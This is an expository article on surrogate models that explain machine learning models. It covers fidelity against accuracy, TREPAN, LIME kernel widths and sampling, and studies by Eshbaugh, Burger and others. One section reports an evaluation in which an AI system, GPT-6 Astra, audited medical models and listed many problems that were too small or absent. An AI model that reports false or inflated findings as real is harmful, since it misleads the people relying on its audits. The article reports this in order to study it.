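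*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, expresses the choice as a single quantity to minimise:

disagreement with the target + λ × complexity

Complexity might be the number of terms or the depth of a tree, and λ sets how much agreement the analyst will give up for a simpler surrogate. If λ is zero, complexity is not penalized. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case, an algorithm that converts any random forest or boosted model into a single decision tree whose outputs match the original's on every input. A bank could replace a 500-tree model with one tree and have perfect agreement, but that tree might be far too large for anyone to follow.

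Counting terms is a crude way to measure a surrogate's complexity, particularly when comparing different kinds of surrogate. In the random-forest comparison, SLIM looked compact because Mairhöfer and colleagues counted its splits but not the coefficients of the formulas in its branches. ART produced the shortest trees, which had only three or four decisions on simulated data with numerical outcomes, but they generally matched the forest's predictions less closely.

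A small gain in R² also does not show whether the added terms matter. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues found in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) that the effects of single inputs and pairs often capture most of the variance in a model's output, so surrogates built from them commonly score high. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026), these effects reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance in a boosted model's predictions across 35 tasks. Leaving out the rest raised the error against real outcomes by a median of 4.1%, but on one task the error grew to about 21 times its original size.

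### The problems it reported

All these scores measure only the surrogate. R² would have been the same if GPT-6 Astra had left its lists of problems and unexpected relationships blank or filled them with nonsense, so the researchers judged the lists separately.

The best result was for the planted flaws, which GPT-6 Astra found in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it found the flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, in a logistic regression, the kind of target that the surrogates matched best.

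However, the task was easier than an open-ended audit, because the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for and most of the flaws were large. The researchers also wrote a script to look for the same three kinds of problem, using a list of known risk factors, and it found all 24.

The rest of the reported problems were less reliable. The program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model, and 655 (60%) failed, where the researchers had expected no more than 10%. A reported step passed if the model's average log-odds jumped by at least 0.25, enough to raise a risk of 21.5% to 26%. Subgroup errors had to be at least as large, and a known risk factor reported as reversed had to have a negative average effect. Reports that matched a planted flaw passed automatically.

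After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by whether the model showed any sign of the reported problem:

| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Present but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

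Most of the failures were reports of real but small effects. In 412 cases, the model did what GPT-6 Astra reported, in the right direction and at least half the stated size, but the effect was below 0.25. Nearly all of these were steps in the boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose outputs are made of steps. Their median size was 0.15, which would raise a risk of 21.5% to 24%. GPT-6 Astra's mistake was to list them as problems that a careful reviewer would want corrected.

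That explanation does not excuse all of the reports. The "too small" group has no lower limit, and about one in eight of its steps was below 0.05. Another 164 reports, 15% of those the program could check, described something it could not find in the model. These contained only 9% of the reported steps but 55% of the checkable claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction. A doctor would probably take such a claim more seriously than a report of a small step.

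A high agreement score did not mean that the list of problems was short or reliable. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 22.5 problems per run for the explainable boosting machines, where its surrogates had an R² of 0.990, and 4.1 for the neural networks, where they had an R² of 0.941. It also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 the first problem listed did not exist.

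### Unexpected relationships in later patients

The researchers also checked whether the models had learned anything about stroke that doctors did not know. GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships in the eight clean models that were not on the researchers' list of established risk factors. The researchers tested each one by adding it to a logistic regression of the later patients' actual outcomes. They counted a relationship as confirmed if its effect was in the predicted direction and its 95% interval excluded zero.

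Only 68 (11%) of the 601 relationships GPT-6 Astra described held. Random pairs of inputs with random directions held 6% of the time, while all 17 established relationships held. The test could have missed some weak but real effects, but ordinary statistics did at least as well as GPT-6 Astra. A regression scan of the training data produced 101 relationships, and 28% of them held. Among relationships that had first passed the same test on the training data, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the scan's held. Counting each relationship once per outcome, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's passed both tests, and the scan had also found 16 of those.

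When the researchers used a standard measure instead of a language model to pick out the strongest interactions in each model, only 10% of those held in later patients. GPT-6 Astra's low rate therefore does not mean that it misread the models. A flexible model learns some of the noise in its training data, and a close imitation of the model copies that noise.

The simulated networks make this clearer, because Liu and Yang knew which relationships they had put into the data. Even when they had planted none, GPT-6 Astra listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run. These were small, real features of the networks, and GPT-6 Astra reported their sizes correctly, but they did not exist in the process that generated the patients. Retraining did not reliably remove such artefacts. Three networks trained on different resamples of one set of simulated patients all showed the same false interactions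 between laboratory values.

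## Linear stand-ins for neural networks: agreement is not accuracy

A surrogate that imitates a model closely also copies the model's mistakes. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s, when they began to extract readable rules from neural networks, which often predicted better than decision trees but were unreadable. A set of rules could be called good because it agreed with the network or because it made correct predictions, and researchers usually wanted both.

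### Growing a tree from queries

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. An ordinary tree-growing program has a fixed set of examples, and each question divides them, so the lowest questions may rest on a handful of cases. TREPAN can make up new inputs and ask the network to label them. It works like this:

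1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's own answers.
2. Find the leaf where another question could raise agreement most, by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 10% of inputs and 40% disagreement scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf with 30% of inputs and 10% disagreement, which scores 0.03.
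3. Generate inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, until there are at least 1,000 cases to choose the question from. A question can take the form "do at least two of these three conditions hold?"
4. Stop when every leaf almost certainly contains a single class, or when the tree has 15 questions.

Craven and Shavlik wanted a readable description that would classify cases in the same way as the network, and they used fidelity to measure whether it did. They also reported accuracy, because a readable tree that predicts well is useful in its own right. In his later thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) gives performance and discovery as the two usual reasons for training a model on examples.

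The table gives their results on test data. C4.5 and ID2-of-3 are algorithms that fit trees directly to the real outcomes.

| Task | Examples | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | ID2-of-3's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
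| Promoters in DNA | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

On the data about promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. Because there are only two possible answers, the network's accuracy, the tree's accuracy and their rate of agreement determine how the errors overlap. The network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, and the tree was right on about three-fifths of those. In about 8.7% of all cases, the tree was wrong and the network was right.

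### Zhou's dilemma

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that whether a tree that corrects the network's errors is a better or worse extraction depends on whether the goal is accuracy or fidelity, a choice most researchers had not made. Zhou had helped develop an extraction algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with some settings, and the reverse with others. The standard framework for judging extracted rules required both, so it gave no reason to prefer either result.

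If the network gets even one input wrong, the rules cannot have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity, because on that input they must either repeat the network's error or disagree with it. Rules that started out more accurate than the network must therefore become less accurate to reach 100% fidelity.

Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two projects. "Rule extraction using neural networks" uses the network only as a tool for building a readable model that predicts well, so the result should not be judged on fidelity. "Rule extraction for neural networks" aims to understand a particular network, so accuracy should play no part in judging the rules. Rules that predict better than the network are undesirable here, because they cannot describe how the network works.

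The conflict is confined to inputs where the network errs, which were only 5.9% of the protein-coding cases. Everywhere else, matching the network and matching the world are the same thing. Agreement also puts a limit on how far the two accuracies can differ, since the tree and the network can score differently only on inputs where they disagree:

|tree's accuracy − network's accuracy| ≤ 1 − label agreement

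For the protein-coding tree, the right-hand side is 7.6%, so the tree's accuracy had to be at least 86.5%. This bound gives some assurance, but both of the trees fitted directly to the data scored above 90%. Craven and Shavlik could not have known from agreement alone whether querying the network had been worthwhile.

Increasing agreement can raise or lower accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to their distillation experiments, the student agreed more with a teacher of its own architecture but became less accurate on test images. When the teacher was an ensemble, a group of networks that predicts much better than a single student, both agreement and accuracy rose.

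The gap between agreement and accuracy can be even wider when a model has to act. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) describes decision trees that imitated programs for driving a simulated car. The largest trees chose the same action as the programs more than 99.9% of the time on new data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A small steering error changes where the car goes next, so a tree can drift into situations that never arose when the original program was driving, and agreement measured on that program's journeys doesn't cover them.

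### A linear surrogate beside a linear baseline

An analyst who fits a linear surrogate to a network could have fitted the same kind of formula to the real outcomes. Eshbaugh compared the two in *Faithful to What?*, which first appeared in June 2025 and reached its fourth version in February 2026. The comparison has three models: a neural network f trained on the outcomes, a linear surrogate g fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline fitted to the outcomes directly. Eshbaugh's linearity score is the R² of the surrogate against the network:

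λ(f) = R²(f, g)

A score of 1 means that the network's outputs are a linear function of its inputs. The score describes the function the network learned, which may be much more or much less linear than the data.

Eshbaugh calculated the score on synthetic data and on real data about medical insurance, concrete strength and California house prices. In several cases, a surrogate with a high score predicted the real outcomes worse than the linear baseline did, even though the surrogate imitated a better model and the baseline ignored it.

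On the concrete data, the surrogate missed about 36% of the variation in the network's outputs, and nearly all of the network's advantage over the baseline seemed to lie in that 36%. An agreement score of 0.64 is mediocre, so this case alone is weak evidence about surrogates that match well.

### Why imitation cannot beat the baseline

These results follow almost entirely from how least squares works. Let y be the outcome and m(x) the true average outcome for people or objects with inputs x. For any linear function g,

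average of (y − g)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (m − g)²

The cross term disappears because y − m averages zero at every x. The first term on the right doesn't depend on g, so the linear function that best fits the outcomes also best fits m. With unlimited data, that function is the linear baseline.

Now write P(h) for the best linear fit to any function h, and write the network as f = m + e, where e is its error. Least squares treats sums term by term, so

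P(f) = P(m) + P(e)

The surrogate P(f) is the baseline P(m) plus the linear part of the network's error. What the baseline leaves unexplained, y − P(m), is uncorrelated with every linear function, including P(e). Hence

surrogate's mean squared error = baseline's mean squared error + average of P(e)²

The last term cannot be negative, so with enough data and a single input distribution, a linear surrogate can at best tie with the baseline, however good the network is. It ties when no linear correction would improve the network's predictions.

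A small example shows how little a high score helps. Return to the bank with equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant, where x1 records an existing loan and x2 a salary, and suppose the bank's average profit on an applicant is m = 3·x1 + x1·x2. A network learns the interaction perfectly but slightly overstates the effect of a loan:

f = 3.3·x1 + x1·x2

The surrogate is 3.3·x1 and the baseline is 3·x1. The surrogate's R² against the network is 10.89/11.89, or about 0.92. The mean squared errors against m are 0.09 for the network, 1.00 for the baseline and 1.09 for the surrogate. The surrogate copies the network's only mistake and omits the interaction that makes the network more accurate than the baseline.

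The concrete result is therefore unsurprising. If a linear surrogate can't beat the linear baseline, the network's whole advantage over the baseline must come from the part of its predictions that the surrogate doesn't capture. This is true whether the surrogate matches the network with an R² of 0.64 or 0.99.

### Different inputs, scarce data

The derivation assumes that the analyst fits and scores everything on the same mix of inputs. A workshop poster that Eshbaugh presented in April 2026 drops that assumption. Its models of California house prices were trained only on the middle 80% of the income range, then scored on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. Prediction error here is the root mean squared error against real prices.

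| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In these three groups, the linearity score is a poor guide to where the surrogate predicts well. The score is nearly the same for the middle and highest groups, but the surrogate's error is 38% larger than the network's in the middle group and 9% smaller in the highest. The lowest group has by far the worst score, yet the surrogate's error exceeds the network's by less there than in the middle group.

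A short expansion shows what happened at the top:

surrogate's squared error − network's squared error = (f − g)² + 2(y − f)(f − g)

On average, the left side is negative for the highest incomes. The first term on the right can't be negative, so the second must be. The network therefore tended to overshoot. Real prices tended to be lower than its predictions where it predicted more than the straight line, and higher where it predicted less. The curves it had learned from middle incomes made its predictions worse outside that range, and the surrogate did better because it hadn't copied those curves.

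Scarce data can also reverse the result, because a baseline fitted to a few noisy outcomes is not the best possible linear fit. If outcomes scatter around the best line with variance s², fitting d weights to n outcomes adds roughly s²·d/n to the mean squared error. With a variance of 4 and ten weights, that is 0.4 for 100 outcomes and 0.04 for 1,000. A surrogate fitted to a network's outputs on plenty of inputs avoids this noise, but it inherits the linear part of the network's error, which was 0.09 in the bank example. With that error, the surrogate is more accurate than the baseline when there are 100 outcomes and less accurate when there are 1,000. But if the network was trained on only the same 100 outcomes, its own error would probably be larger.

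TREPAN's results fit this pattern. Its trees beat the better of the two directly fitted trees by 7.2 percentage points on the 303 heart patients, but by only 0.5 points on the 20,000 stretches of protein-coding DNA. Four datasets are too few to establish a trend, and TREPAN also had the advantage of choosing its own queries.

Stronger evidence comes from *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025), which compared student networks trained on the true labels with students trained on a teacher network's outputs. The teacher learned from a full dataset, and the students from part or all of it. With a tenth of a set of photographs in 100 categories, students trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, and those trained on the teacher's outputs scored 25.5 points higher. With all the photographs, the difference was 2.1 points. Much of the larger gain presumably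 came from the nine-tenths of the data that only the teacher had seen.

The benefit also depends on the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues took teachers trained on a large general collection of images and adjusted only the last layer for each of six new tasks. On five of the tasks, students that imitated the teacher were more accurate on average than students that learned from the true labels. The exception was the largest task, with 75,750 photographs of food, where the teacher was only 70.8% accurate. Imitation produced students with 75.1% accuracy there, compared with 81.8% for the true labels. Among language models, Ramesh and colleagues found that learning from a teacher that had not been trained for the task could cut a student's performance by up to 40%.

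### Should a surrogate copy mistakes?

An auditor who uses surrogates might consider all of this irrelevant. If a bank's model wrongly refuses good customers, a surrogate that accepts them hides the error the auditor is looking for. Bewley takes this view and calls a surrogate that generalises better than its target "an actively bad result". In Zhou's terms, Eshbaugh has judged a surrogate built for one project by the standard of the other.

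The reply is right about accuracy, because a bank that keeps its network doesn't need to deploy the surrogate. But the literature still blurs the distinction between accuracy and fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues cite work that computes fidelity for each class against either the model's predictions or the true labels, and the version that uses the true labels is ordinary accuracy.

But the reply doesn't cover every question about the network. Engineers usually choose a neural network because it predicts better than a simple formula, and they may want to know why. A linear surrogate cannot tell them, however closely it agrees with the network. R² weights each part of the network's behaviour by how much it contributes to variation in the output, and the network's advantage may come from a part that contributes very little. Tuning the surrogate to raise its score would not help as long as it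 stayed linear.

A better approach is to explain the difference between the network and the baseline. In the bank example, the difference is 0.3·x1 + x1·x2. A small decision tree fitted to it could show that the effect of a loan depends on whether the applicant is salaried, an interaction that the surrogate with an R² of 0.92 did not capture. The analyst would still need real outcomes to tell which parts of the difference are improvements and which are errors.

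A high linearity score supports the claim that a linear formula comes close to the network's outputs on inputs like those tested, but it does not support claims about how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this limit remains even when the network predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the network perfectly.

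They reason that a test of prediction compares the model's outputs with outcomes, and a test of faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither test shows what causes the outcomes. A bank's network might predict defaults very well from postcodes, and a surrogate might correctly show that the network relies on them, but moving a borrower to another postcode would not make the loan any safer. A more detailed account of the network, even one that traced its internal circuits, would add information only about the network.

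Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that other evidence supports them, such as established theory, systems that are already understood, or experiments on what is being studied. Most of the unexpected relationships in the stroke models did not hold when checked in later patients, which is a much easier test than an experiment.

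## Local linear explanations: how the neighbourhood sets the score

A linear surrogate fitted to a network across all inputs leaves out the curves and interactions that are the reason to use a network. A local surrogate partly avoids this problem because it only has to match the network near one input. But the analyst has to decide what counts as near, and that decision changes both the agreement score and the explanation.

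### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. To explain why the bank's model refused one applicant, LIME does the following:

1. Make up several thousand applicants by randomly changing the features.
2. Query the target for its output on each of them.
3. Give each made-up applicant a weight, which is larger the more closely they resemble the real one.
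4. Fit a small linear model to the outputs, counting each applicant in proportion to their weight.
5. Report the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(g(z) − f(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the made-up inputs z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues simply ruled out any surrogate with more than a chosen number of features. The weight π(z) comes from a formula called a kernel:

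π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between z and the input being explained, and σ is the kernel width. With a width of 1, a made-up applicant at distance 1 gets 37% of the full weight and one at distance 2 gets about 2%. With a width of 2, those figures rise to 78% and 37%.

Local linear explanations can reveal faults that a model's accuracy does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

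The standard software, the lime package, has default settings that users may not notice. According to its documentation, it draws numerical features from a normal distribution centred on the average of the training data, not on the person in question. It also sorts each numerical feature into four bins. The surrogate then uses only whether a made-up applicant falls in the same bin as the real one, so the explanation is about ranges of values. In an example from *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the explanation is that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important", not that feature 3 is.

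The package also returns an R² for each surrogate. But Han and colleagues knew of no implementation that held some of the made-up inputs out of the fitting, so a surrogate fitted to only a few can score well by overfitting.

### What the kernel width does

A target with one feature shows how much the width matters. Measure the feature in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that

f = x³ − x

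The person is exactly average, so x = 0. The target's slope is 3x² − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0, so a small increase in the feature lowers the output. The slope is positive when x is above about 0.58 or below about −0.58.

LIME draws x from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Multiplying that distribution by the kernel gives another normal distribution with a smaller variance:

s² = σ²/(σ² + 2)

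For normally distributed inputs, the slope of the best straight line equals the target's average slope. The average of x² is s², so with plenty of samples and no penalty, the surrogate's slope is 3s² − 1. The table lists the results for a few widths, with each R² computed on the same weighted samples.

| Kernel width | Surrogate's slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
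| No weighting | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The feature appears to lower the output, have no effect or raise it, depending on the width of the neighbourhood. Each slope is a correct average for its own neighbourhood. The score also does not fall steadily as the neighbourhood grows. The surrogate with no weighting scores higher than the one with a width of 2, although its slope is further from the target's slope at the point being explained.

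When a model is smooth, the coefficients of the linear explanation approach the model's local slope as the kernel narrows. The output of the bank's 500 trees is flat between jumps, so a narrow enough kernel puts nearly all the weight on a flat stretch, and every coefficient is close to zero. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that jumps are common in tabular data with categorical features, and that it is unclear what a linear approximation means there.

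The package's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or about 2.6 for 12 columns. The textbook chapter *LIME* questions where the 0.75 comes from and calls the choice of neighbourhood an unsolved problem. It recommends trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense. Researchers use very different settings. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and 200 samples per explanation, compared with the package's default of 5,000 samples. Another option is to choose the width that scores best, but this has its own problems.

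LIME can give a misleading explanation even when the target is linear. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the coefficients that LIME with default bins should give for any linear target, and tests the result on 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that have no effect. Its weighting formula differs slightly from the one above. With a width of 1, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the two features matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished but that of x₁ did not.

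The bins cause this, because a coefficient in the binned surrogate is the difference between the target's weighted average output inside the person's bin and outside it. At a width of 0.53, the average of x₂ happened to be the same inside and outside, so the feature dropped out of the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg also found that features the linear target ignored correctly got coefficients near zero, apart from sampling noise.

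A narrower kernel cannot fully make up for samples drawn in the wrong place. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) applied LIME to a random forest that separated two interlocking crescents of points. LIME drew boundaries with similar slopes for three points in different parts of the data, even though the forest's own boundary ran in a different direction near each one. They also measured local agreement on several datasets, with 1 as a perfect score. On credit data, LIME averaged 0.67 with the default kernel width and 0.70 with a narrower one. Drawing the samples around the nearest point where the model's prediction changed raised the average to 0.85.

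### Disagreement near the point

Burger measured how much a neighbourhood-wide score can hide, using a neural network trained on a similar pair of crescents. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each point, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate (a linear formula converted into a probability) to 3,000 inputs scattered around it with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, then scored the surrogate on another 4,500 inputs.

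| Distance from the point | Share of samples | Mean squared difference | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The overall figure is the average of the regional ones, weighted by their share of the samples:

0.043 × 0.1094 + 0.174 × 0.0838 + 0.783 × 0.0437 ≈ 0.0535

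This matches the reported 0.0536 apart from rounding. The region nearest the point has twice the overall disagreement but contributes less than a tenth of the total. If the surrogate had matched the target perfectly on those 4.3% of samples, overall disagreement would have fallen only to about 0.049.

The share is small because of how Burger drew the samples. With two features and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of landing within a distance r of the point is 1 − exp(−r²/2), or 4.4% for r = 0.3. With ten features it would be less than two in a billion, so checking a small region would take a very large number of samples.

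Burger calls the skill score introduced earlier Target-Model Skill. The reference predictor here is a constant, the target's average output on the inputs used for fitting. Burger calculated the score separately for each of 50 points and averaged the results. Over the whole neighbourhood, the surrogates removed about 74% of the constant's disagreement with the target. Near the points, they removed only 26%. Because the constant is an average over the whole neighbourhood, it may be well above or below the target's outputs close to the point. If the constant had been the target's average output in the inner region alone, the surrogates' skill there could not have been higher and would probably have been lower.

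At the 50 points themselves, the surrogates' probabilities differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. If the network gave an applicant a probability of 0.5, a typical surrogate would give about 0.3 or 0.7.

Burger deliberately chose hard cases, points on the network's decision boundary, where its output tends to change fastest. These cases matter because borderline applicants are the ones most likely to ask what they could have done differently. The surrogates also lacked LIME's kernel, which would have given nearby inputs more influence. The result therefore shows that a local surrogate can have a respectable average score and still be worst at its own centre, but not that every local surrogate is.

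The averaging can also make a good explanation look bad. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) separates the error on inputs that get the same score from the explanation as the case being explained from the error on all other inputs. An explanation can be nearly right on the first group, which is the group it is about, and still have a large overall error because of the second.

### The same score with a different top feature

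In another experiment, Burger changed how LIME drew its samples to see how the coefficients changed. The model being explained was a random forest trained on six features from American census records, including age, weekly hours, occupation and marital status. Burger explained its predictions for 250 records, 25 from each of ten random splits of the data.

For each record, Burger found the 150 most similar people in the training data and drew 1,500 samples from them, keeping each person's features together. The surrogate fitted to these samples was the reference. Burger then fitted other surrogates to a fresh draw from the same 150 people, and to versions of the original samples with some columns shuffled. Shuffling keeps every value but changes which values appear together, so one person's age might end up with another's working hours. The last surrogate used LIME's own sampler. Burger scored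 all of them on the 50 most similar people in held-out data.

| Samples | Top-ranked feature differed from reference | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.0064 |
| Fresh draw | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the most important feature at least twice as often as a fresh draw did, while the agreement score barely changed. An analyst with only the scores would have had no reason to prefer one set of coefficients to another. Even the fresh draw is a little worrying, because repeating the same procedure would have given one person in twelve a different main reason.

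LIME's own sampler did worse on both counts, but this comparison is harder to interpret. It draws each feature separately and from the range of the whole training set instead of from 150 similar people, so several things changed at once. Burger also scored every surrogate on real people similar to the one in question, which favours surrogates fitted to such people. A surrogate fitted to a wider range of inputs may describe that range better.

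Equal scores can go with different coefficients whenever the target has interactions. Return to the bank, with x1 = +1 for an existing loan and x2 = +1 for a salary (−1 otherwise), and suppose that

f = 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x1·x2

The model's coefficient for a loan (x1) is 0.4 for salaried applicants and 0.2 for the self-employed. A linear surrogate has only one coefficient for the loan, so it gives an average that depends on the mix of applicants the analyst fitted it to. Suppose loans are equally common in both groups. If three-quarters of the fitting inputs are salaried applicants, the best surrogate is 0.35·x1 + 0.3·x2, and the loan ranks above the salary (x2). If only a quarter are salaried, the best surrogate is 0.25·x1 + 0.3·x2, and the salary ranks first.

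On a population where all four combinations are equally common, each surrogate has a mean squared difference of 0.0125 and an R² of 0.93. Both 0.35 and 0.25 are correct averages, but for different groups of people, and the score doesn't show which group the explanation is about. Curves have the same effect, as the target x³ − x showed, because a straight line averages slopes that differ from place to place.

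The surrogate may also rely on the wrong feature, as with debt and postcode at the bank. In census records, "husband" almost always goes with "married", so a surrogate may use one when the forest uses only the other. Burger measured how far the coefficients moved, not which were correct, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found a similar pattern on the same census data after changing only the precision of the ages given to a random forest. Patel rounded ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time. LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every case. But with three bands of equal width, the typical change in the age coefficient was 3.2 times as large as the change from rerunning LIME.

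Patel also compared the results with repeated runs on unchanged data. In four of the six versions, the coefficient moved no more than it did between two of those runs, even with 5,000 samples per run. Without that comparison, ordinary noise would have looked like an effect of rounding. An R² of about 0.54 is also a poor fit, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. Switching LIME's default bins back on raised the median to 0.62, but that surrogate describes age ranges instead of age.

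### Impossible applicants

LIME and similar methods query the target on made-up records, some of which describe people who could not exist. Burger tested this on five numerical features from the census data: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Adding independent normal noise to real records produced a physically impossible value, such as a negative capital gain, in 72.9% of draws. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%.

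This happens because most people have no capital gains and no capital losses, so both features are zero. Symmetrical noise added to zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two features becomes negative with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Resampling real records produced no values outside the allowed limits.

LIME's own sampler broke a limit in only 0.2% of draws, but on a different set of six features. The only numerical ones were age and weekly hours, which both usually lie well above zero. LIME also draws numerical values from a normal distribution, so it would presumably have produced many impossible people too if capital gains had been included.

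Limits on single features also fail to rule out impossible combinations of values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example, from census data, of a person who has never married but whose family role is "husband". Burger tried to catch such cases by measuring how far each made-up person was from real ones. This check flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real held-out records.

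Critics argue that the target model's outputs for such queries mean little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them "extrapolation, not interpretation", because the model's training data contained no inputs like these. A surrogate fitted to them may use much of its limited flexibility to match outputs that no real applicant will ever receive.

The defence is that an explanation of a model sometimes needs unusual inputs. In the example of debt and postcode, only a query about someone with heavy debts and a good postcode can show which of the two the model uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this argument on real loans in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They compared a version of SHAP that freely combines features from different people with one that respects the correlations in the data.

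Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top features to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the ranking from the version that mixes features freely. The other version had ranked some features highly merely because they were correlated with the ones the model used, and changing those features didn't affect the prediction. However, the model was a logistic regression, which applies the same formula everywhere, so strange inputs couldn't make an explanation of it misleading, and a neural network or a forest would be a harder test.

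The result reversed when the goal was to find relationships in the data. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The version of SHAP that accounted for correlations found more of the 40 than the version that ignored them. The researchers concluded that the right choice depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data.

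Burger accepts that hypothetical inputs are legitimate when the analyst says they are the subject. This defence covers the indebted applicant with a good postcode, who could exist, but it is much weaker for a negative capital gain. A tree model treats a negative gain exactly like a gain of zero, because its training data contained no values below zero and so none of its splits separate the two. If half of the made-up people have negative gains, the feature varies across half the surrogate's samples without affecting the output, and the surrogate will tend to understate how much capital gains matter for everyone else.

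## Tuning a surrogate to raise its score

Because the neighbourhood, the sampler and the number of features all affect a surrogate's score, an analyst can try many combinations and keep the one that scores best. Several published methods automate this search. The higher score may mean that the surrogate has improved, but it may also mean that the test inputs happened to suit it or that the search made the test easier.

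### Three automated searches

*BELLATREX* explains one prediction of a random forest at a time. A forest of 100 trees applies 100 rules to each person, one per tree, and Bellatrex picks up to three of them to represent the rest. It keeps the trees whose outputs are closest to the forest's, groups similar rules and takes one rule from each group. Three settings control the result: how many trees to keep (20, 50 or 80), how far to compress the descriptions of the rules (to two dimensions, to five or not at all) and how many groups to form (one, two or three). For each person, Bellatrex tries all 27 combinations and keeps the one whose output is closest to the forest's.

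The search therefore scores each candidate on a single input. It needs no held-out data, because the analyst can look up the forest's output for that input. But with 27 tries, one candidate may come close by coincidence. Suppose the candidates' outputs were unrelated and each fell at random within 0.1 of the forest's. The average miss would be 0.05, but the closest of the 27 would miss by only 0.1/28 on average, or about 0.004. Real candidates share many trees, so the effect is smaller, and every rule does come from the forest. Even so, a near-perfect match at one point is little evidence that the chosen rules are typical of the other 97 or more trees.

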